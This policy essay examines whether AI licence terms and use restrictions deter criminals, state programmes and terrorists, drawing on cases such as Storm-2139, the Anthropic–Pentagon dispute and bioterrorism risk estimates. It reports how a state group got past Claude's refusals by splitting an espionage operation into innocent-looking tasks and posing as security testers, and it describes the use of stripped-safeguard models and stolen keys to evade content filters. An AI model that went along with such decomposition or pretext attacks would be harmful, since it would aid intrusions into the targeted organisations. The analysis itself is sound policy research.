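The decoy site's visitors saw the warning just before they would have entered, and British gamers saw an advert while looking for an attack to buy. People about to misuse an AI model don't see its licence at that point, because it is in a folder downloaded weeks ago or behind a link that hardly anyone opens.

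The warnings also referred to someone who could plausibly be watching. Most people have heard that police can trace an internet address, and it's easy to believe that a computer's owner can see who is using it. But Meta can't see what people do on their own laptops, and they have little reason to think it can.

Almost all of these threats also involved a criminal penalty. The exception is the record industry's campaign, which instead brought thousands of lawsuits and drew plenty of news coverage. A use restriction is backed by neither a criminal penalty nor a campaign of that kind unless the forbidden act is already a crime, in which case the threat comes from the criminal law.

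Developers could copy the timing by displaying a warning as soon as a user asks for something forbidden. A hosted chatbot can truthfully add that the company keeps records. An application built on an open-weight model could display the same words, but the claim about records would often be false. The warning might still stop people who hadn't known about the law, as the decoy site's warning may have done for some of the men there.

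### Criminals with plenty of models to choose from

Professional criminals respond to risk by hiding, moving to countries that won't extradite them, and sometimes retiring, as a few booter operators did after the seizures. But a contract claim adds almost nothing to the prison sentence they already risk, and a developer that brought one would have to compete with the victims for whatever money the police hadn't seized.

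Developers don't seem to have tried to enforce their licences. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, published in late 2024, reports that Meta did not respond to a question about how often it enforced Llama's terms, and that no public case of enforcement could be found. Criminals were already using Llama models by then. Researchers at Indiana University had found that many of the AI hacking tools for sale on the dark web ran on altered versions of Llama 2, and one ransomware hacker described using Llama to sift through the data from a break-in.

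A criminal who did worry about one model's licence could easily find another model. In July 2026 Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure of about 600 for 2024, so the number had grown about tenfold in two years.

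These are counts of uploads, many of which are probably near-copies of the same few models, and they don't show a tenfold increase in criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that doing so just "turns a model into an answering machine", and many people want such a model for harmless reasons. Altering a model that has an open-source licence such as MIT doesn't break a rule.

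A criminal needs only one capable model. In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A version with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

Hugging Face's own content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another altered GLM-5.3 with a less explicit name, and that users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left others.

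Removing more of the models whose safeguards have been stripped out would probably hinder beginners. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, pointed out that determined criminals could do the stripping themselves. Removing the models also wouldn't recall the copies people already have, which *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes as almost impossible to trace or destroy.

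Criminals who prefer a hosted model can buy access from someone else. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper because attackers had combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other programs use a hosted model.

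An illegal reseller might sell access to an account that it has stolen or opened under a false name. The buyer never has to accept the provider's terms, and the provider sees only the name on the account. A ban therefore can't bind or deter a customer who deals only with the reseller.

The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation worried about these attacks would do better to update its systems than to rely on licence restrictions.

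### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to make forbidden images. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a hosted service, in this case the one through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools and others supplied them to users, often at different prices for different levels of service. The users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

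Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, which allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four of them, known online as Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri, and placed them in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

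Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) discusses the company's customer agreement and its code of conduct for AI over several pages, but none of its seven claims is for breach of contract. The claims are for computer misuse, breaking digital locks, supplying tools to break them, misleading use of Microsoft's trademark, racketeering, interference with Microsoft's computers, and interference with its contracts with customers. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the suit as a trademark case.

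A contract claim would have been awkward, because the defendants used other people's keys to get in and had apparently never agreed to any terms for those accounts. The last claim concerns the victims' contracts instead. Microsoft argues that the group stole from paying customers by running down their balances.

The complaint also covers three people who, as far as Microsoft could tell, had not made anything that violated its terms. Microsoft sued them for using stolen access. It could have brought nearly the same case even if its code of conduct had allowed every kind of image. The terms mattered indirectly, because part of the claim about digital locks concerns how the defendants got round the filters that enforce Microsoft's content rules.

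For each of the two digital-lock claims, Microsoft asked for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. At 2,500 violations, the second option comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. A court in Virginia would have trouble collecting any of that money from someone in Iran.

The lawsuit alarmed some members of the group. Microsoft, which was monitoring their channels, reports that they speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and what would happen to them. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details and photographs, so not everybody was frightened. Microsoft describes the effect as "a powerful deterrent impact", but it is the plaintiff and does not say how many members gave up.

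Much of the alarm seems to have been about losing anonymity. One post that Microsoft reproduced mocks Fiz for leaking a real first name on code-sharing sites. Causing that kind of alarm takes months of investigation and then a court order, not just a code of conduct, and few developers would go to such lengths for every user who breaks their terms.

The main interruption came before the lawsuit, when Microsoft denied the group access by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys. By Microsoft's own account, the group's fraudulent use of the service would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024, and would probably resume if the group got new keys. The complaint also alleges that one defendant had adapted the tools to work with what looked like stolen Google keys, and that others could use the tools with several more companies' models. If so, the group had alternatives to Microsoft's service.

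No judgment or criminal charge against the group appears to be public. When the case began, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end" (*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, 2025).

Another Microsoft case gives that doubt some support. The company sued three people in Vietnam over bots that had helped create hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts, which criminals used for ransomware and other attacks. Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft, announced a second injunction in July 2024 after the defendants had apparently violated the first. A proposed *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* in what appears to be the same case would have the court rule by default, as courts do when defendants fail to respond.

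### Closing criminals' accounts

Terms still help providers justify closing accounts, because a provider can point to the clause the customer broke. This is useful if the customer turns out to be a legitimate business that could challenge the closure legally. But closing a criminal's account works by shutting them out, whether or not they have heard of the terms, and it works only on hosted models.

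Criminals do lose something useful when their accounts are closed. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including breaches linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters and a business of sorts in which Chinese undergraduates wrote code to exploit software flaws. If these people relied on Claude when thousands of models without safeguards were free, they must have thought it was better or more convenient.

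Hosted models may not have a large advantage over open ones. Perrigo reports that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the best hosted ones. A gang that loses its account and moves to an open model gives up a few months of progress, and may not lose even that if it can find a reseller.

Resold access also makes it harder to shut criminals out. A provider can't simply close a stolen account, because it belongs to a legitimate customer who may be running a business on it. Microsoft had to work out which requests came from the customer and which from the thief, then replace the keys of every affected company. The stolen keys were in use from at least 26 July to 17 September 2024, and the group made thousands of harmful images during the scheme.

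## State programmes, as adversaries and as customers

An intelligence service can get hold of a model by using stolen keys, as Storm-2139 did, opening false accounts, or downloading the weights. Governments also buy access openly, under contracts that their lawyers have read. Unlike gangs and companies, a government can change the law or use it against the supplier.

A state that uses a model without permission is an adversary, one that has signed a contract is a customer, and one that uses its legal powers against the licence terms is acting as a sovereign. A state can be more than one of these at once. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, had been Anthropic's customer since 2024. In March 2026 it declared the company a national security risk while still using its software.

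### Suing a government

Foreign governments have broad immunity from private lawsuits, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lets US courts hear cases about a foreign state's commercial activity. Judges look at the type of transaction and ignore its purpose, so an army that orders boots has engaged in commerce, and an army that subscribes to a chatbot probably has too. A provider might therefore win a judgment for breach of contract, but it would struggle to collect because the Act protects military property from seizure.

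Covert use is harder to fit into the exceptions to state immunity. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a US citizen living in Maryland accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware and recording his calls. A federal appeals court rejected the case because the relevant exception requires the whole wrong to happen in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. A developer suing a foreign intelligence service for misusing its model would probably face the same objection.

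The US government lets people sue it for breach of contract and copyright infringement, but generally only for money. A court might make the army pay Meta for misusing Llama, but it would almost never order the army to stop.

Secrecy makes a licence harder to enforce against a government. A developer can't see what happens on a classified network, and if it sues, the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The companies' defence depended on secret technology, so the Supreme Court declined to resolve the dispute and left each side with what it already had.

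A military hacker following orders has little to fear from the police at home, and the licensor usually can't enforce the licence against them either. This weakens licence restrictions where they should add the most deterrence, which is where no other law threatens the user. International law does forbid some state conduct, such as biological weapons programmes, but a government willing to break a treaty is unlikely to be deterred by Meta's licence terms.

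### Models used without permission

The Chinese researchers who built a military tool on Llama published their work openly. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six people from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering military intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters learned of it from a paper the researchers had published that June.

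Meta's terms forbade military use. Its public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". No lawsuit or other public sanction followed. Transformer called the statement meaningless because Meta had no means of stopping anyone, and noted that the "safety layer" Meta advertised was an optional download.

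The paper is poor evidence of a working weapon. The team had trained its model on about 100,000 military dialogues, a very small amount, and Reuters couldn't establish what the system could do. But the team named Llama in a published paper, so it evidently wasn't afraid of Llama's owner. Chinese military researchers also need Llama less now that Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

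A secret user leaves fewer clues. CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that spreads pro-Russian stories, and John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, is said to run it. In 2024 Recorded Future, a company that tracks such campaigns, found chatbot instructions left in some of the articles and thought the network was probably using OpenAI's models. By September 2025, according to the company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the network was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own equipment and had added at least 200 websites since March.

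CopyCop moved from a hosted OpenAI model to Llama 3, an open-weight model whose policy also banned disinformation. OpenAI could have closed CopyCop's accounts, but CopyCop had no account with Meta, so Meta's ban was easier to ignore. The move was displacement, though other motives, such as cost, may have contributed.

In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation behind much of the work. The Treasury said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had helped pay for a server for AI tools and for the rent of the flat that housed it. A year later the EU sanctioned Dougan, who has denied working for the Russian government. The network's expansion in 2025 suggests that the first round of sanctions did little to deter it, and a letter from Meta is unlikely to have been more effective.

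Anthropic had much more evidence when it caught a state group using Claude on its own servers. In September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. In its report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

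Anthropic's terms forbade breaking into computer systems. The attackers seem to have ignored the contract and planned around the model's refusals. They split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic investigated for about ten days, during which it closed accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. China denied involvement, and some security specialists complained that the report lacked the technical details they needed to check it. A state can easily replace a closed account, but exposure does more damage to a spying operation because victims look for intruders and change their passwords. The risk of exposure could deter some groups from using hosted models, but they would then probably run a model that nobody else can monitor, as CopyCop did.

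Outsiders knew about the campaign because Anthropic chose to disclose it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and an AI-assisted espionage campaign by a state qualified immediately. But the paper notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only once harm has occurred. SB 53's main thresholds are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, and spies who steal documents would seldom reach either.

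### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

When a state buys openly, the supplier knows who its customer is, has a contract with it and can withdraw the service. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

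A Microsoft review published that May had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft looked again after the *Guardian*'s report. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft had not read the customer's data. The new review relied on the company's own business records, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account.

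The sanction came late, after journalists had detected the breach, and it was narrow, since Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military continued. The prospect of losing Microsoft had not stopped the unit from building the archive. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the archive out within days of the first report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the *Guardian* is right, the unit lost a convenient supplier but kept the recordings.

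Israel could complain but had no practical way to force an American company to restore the service. Anthropic's dispute in 2026, by contrast, was with its own country's government.

### Two clauses in the Pentagon's contract

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, special versions of Anthropic's model, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin writes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that those companies had accepted terms looser than the commercial ones. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

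Lin calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

For a long time the Pentagon didn't seem to mind the clauses. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

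Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

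The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say in lawful operations. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the bans would otherwise have applied without exception. A commander could still reasonably dislike having to call a company for permission in an emergency.

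Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because the department then can't be sure what it will be able to do.

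Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin observes that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous, while the second implied the military couldn't do without it.

Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped or barred Claude.

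The government then acted as though it still wanted the product. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

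### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026), so two courts heard challenges and reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to pick another supplier.

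On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motives don't matter. When Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, the judges answered that it shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

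Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", in a list with words like "sabotage", should mean something deceptive. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it wouldn't permit.

The judges also disagreed about what had provoked the government, which affects how much the case shows about use restrictions. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of an "arrogant" critic. If Lin was right, a quieter supplier might have kept the same two clauses, as Anthropic did until the autumn of 2025.

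Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, thought the clauses caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his chronology. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since it was founded, and the Pentagon had given it work anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January, and the talks continued. Officials acted only after the company rejected the new term. The dates support his view, but the refusal was itself a public statement, so they don't fully separate the two explanations.

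On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

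### Claude and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon was still using Claude. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend the designation during the case, and the judges declined in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

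The software company Palantir supplies Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

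Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established what, if anything, Claude did in the Minab strike. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played a part. It is plausible that he didn't know, because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts.

Even a large role for Claude would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, which banned lethal autonomous warfare. A system that suggests targets for an officer to approve is not autonomous in the usual sense, but it is unclear how much attention each approval gets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many officers can work at once, so the pace alone doesn't show that anyone skipped the checks. Still, a military working this way could go a long way towards automated killing without clearly breaching the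 clause.

A supplier that can't monitor a customer can find out about breaches only by asking or by reading the news, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's asking as a sign of disloyalty. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about the use of Claude. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir. Michael later cited the conversation as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

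Public regulation doesn't fill the gap, because existing regulations leave out military uses. Gomez and colleagues followed this exclusion, so their rules discarded one of the ten incidents they tested, a case of military AI targeting, regardless of the harm.

### Whether a contract can deter a state

The Pentagon could have broken the two clauses without Anthropic seeing it, but it spent about three months trying to remove them instead. This is good evidence that contracts have some effect on what states do, and the most likely explanation is similar to the one for companies. The department and the platform companies that had accepted Anthropic's terms all had their own lawyers, and some of the people involved might have refused to take part in a breach or told a journalist.

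The department also stood to lose future versions of Claude, which Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic couldn't turn off a model already in use, but it could decline to supply the next one. In its remarks about new versions, the D.C. Circuit in effect acknowledged this threat. According to Defense News, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

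None of this proves that the clauses prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department wanted to do neither. If that was true, the clauses had little to deter, and the dispute was about who decides. Officials may also have wanted to keep borderline uses open, such as analysing large collections of data that happen to include Americans. If an official avoids such a use because a lawyer has doubts about the contract, the clauses have deterred that official, but outsiders are unlikely to hear of it because of secrecy.

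The Pentagon could also change supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. Replacing Claude was still inconvenient, since the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove it.

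Anthropic lost far more by keeping the clauses than the Pentagon had risked by breaking them. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Some may do so even if they don't have to, because a firm that depends on military work has little to gain by testing how far the ruling extends.

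Until a court rules otherwise, the case is more likely to deter other developers from writing such clauses than to stop the military from doing what the clauses forbid. In asking for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but Henderson had made much the same point in her dissent, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

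A use restriction should have most effect on a government that needs the supplier, can't easily replace it and has no power over it. Unit 8200 had no power over Microsoft but apparently found another cloud provider. A police force or ministry in a small country that builds its services on a hosted American model might come closer to meeting all three conditions. It could still switch to an open-weight model, but it would have to run the computers itself and perhaps accept a somewhat weaker system.

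## Does catastrophic misuse come from people who would heed a licence?

Sceptics conclude that use restrictions do almost nothing about catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate or reckless use of a model that contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two clauses from a contract, but a government secretly building a biological weapon would not bother to renegotiate its AI supplier's terms, and neither would a terrorist group planning a massacre.

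Their argument has four premises:

1. Most expected catastrophic misuse comes from people who intend mass harm or from state programmes.
2. They already face far heavier sanctions than a licence carries, or none that can reach them.
3. They can obtain a capable model without dealing with anyone who would enforce its terms.
4. A threat that adds nothing to the expected cost of an act does not deter it.

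If all four premises are true, licence terms barely reduce the risk. The first premise is about expected harm, which is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as the certain loss of 1,000 lives. Past attacks are too rare to estimate expected harm from, but they show what kind of people have tried.

### A cult, a state and an insider

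Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. Peter Bergen, recounting the attack in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that the cult had recruited scientists and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 the cult had sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but it used a vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Japan hanged the cult's leader and twelve followers in 2018. The threat of the death penalty hadn't deterred them, so the threat of a software company suing for breach of contract presumably wouldn't have either.

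In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to expand its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992. A government that broke a treaty with its main rivals for two decades would not have obeyed a licence.

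In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent them and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with a career to lose.

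All three cases fit the first premise. The deadliest, the Sverdlovsk leak, was an accident that killed more people than the subway attack and the letters combined. But it happened inside a secret weapons programme, so even if accidents account for a large share of the risk, a licence would not necessarily influence the people responsible.

Most other attempts achieved little. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but according to Bergen it produced only weak mustard gas and crude chlorine bombs. Would-be ricin attackers in Britain, Germany and India never used their poison. By contrast, one man with semi-automatic weapons killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

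Bergen nonetheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology could end this run of failures, partly because AI executives, rather than politicians, are raising the alarm this time. But executives can gain from having people think their products are powerful. Others expect less change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

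If these arguments are right, terrorists with exotic weapons account for a smaller share of the total risk, while states and careless institutions account for a larger one. That could strengthen or weaken the case for licences, depending on which of those two groups accounts for most of the increase.

### Powerful actors and numerous ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to examine which actors pose the greatest biological risk. The model assumes that an actor must complete a series of steps to release a dangerous organism. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

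An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose ten state programmes each have a 90% chance of completing any given step, a million amateurs each have a 1% chance, and everyone tries the job once. If the job takes four steps, the programmes succeed 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 times on average, and the amateurs 1,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.01 times. If it takes two steps, the programmes succeed about eight times and the amateurs 100 times.

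Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor would probably be behind any release, but that weaker actors could quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps required fell. Montague (2023) summarises the same paper as arguing that graduate students and amateur biologists, as a group, represent most of the danger. That summary describes the case where few steps are required, not the paper's main result. Montague also notes that the conclusion might not hold if one step were much harder than the others.

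AI could shorten the chain by doing some of the steps or teaching people how to do them. Some of the risk would then move from governments, which are immune from most lawsuits, to individuals who can be sued. But a licence is unlikely to deter a postdoc who wants to start an epidemic. The model measures what actors can do, but not what they want or fear. Of the "malicious or incompetent actors" in Montague's summary, only the incompetent ones might realistically heed a licence.

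Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated one part of this risk, the chance that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimate begins with about 150,000 people who have a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a science or engineering bachelor's degree, and 200 million others. It multiplies these numbers by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the attack causes an epidemic.

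Righetti estimates the present risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If AI enabled another 10% of the science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the risk would rise to about 1.0% a year and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. In Righetti's central estimates, most of the added risk comes from the graduates, because they far outnumber biology PhDs.

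The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher one. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. These figures all concern people who have already decided to start an epidemic, so they support the first premise for this kind of attack. They leave out state programmes and accidents, so they can't show what share of all catastrophic risk such people represent.

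### Whom current threat models include

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and co-authors (October 2026), examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that Casper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage, thresholds like those in California's SB 53. Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a leading hosted model with poor safeguards.

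A ban on weapons work would do very little to prevent the attack in that prediction, because the attacker is a terrorist and the weakness is in the model or its safeguards. The paper also discusses distributors, for whom licences are more promising because a company that passes models on can be identified and located.

Developers' safety policies also concentrate on malicious people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' policies, though those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia contain none. OpenAI's policy mentions novices with a basic technical background, terrorists and professional hackers. Google DeepMind's lists "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical and biological weapons, and well-resourced states for cyberattacks. The policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models,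 describes someone with a computer science student's skills, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing.

Nearly all the descriptions are about skill and money. Anthropic's comes closest to addressing deterrence when it mentions actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", whom a licence by definition can't reach. None of the quoted descriptions covers a respectable laboratory taking a foolish risk. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions, although these developers can't monitor or stop anyone after a release.

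These sources support the first premise less than they seem to, because their scope meant they were bound to find people who intend harm. The Belfer Center set out to study terrorism, Righetti chose lone attackers, and the companies' policies deal with deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, covers a wider range of dangers but does not divide the risk by actor. It describes an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps experts or enables novices, and notes that data on states' use of AI are often classified. The first premise is plausible, but no public evidence shows how large a share "most" is.

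### Sanctions, access and added threats

The second premise is convincing when applied to people about to carry out an attack. In the United States, developing a biological weapon can already bring life imprisonment, and a licence adds almost nothing to that deterrent.

This argument is less convincing for someone who hasn't yet committed to an attack. A person who asks a chatbot about toxins out of anger or curiosity has often broken no law, so losing the account may be the first sanction they have faced. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack. A threat acts on the rate of attempts, and probably works best before a person has joined a group or bought any materials. A few people might drop the idea at that stage, though nobody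 seems to have measured how many.

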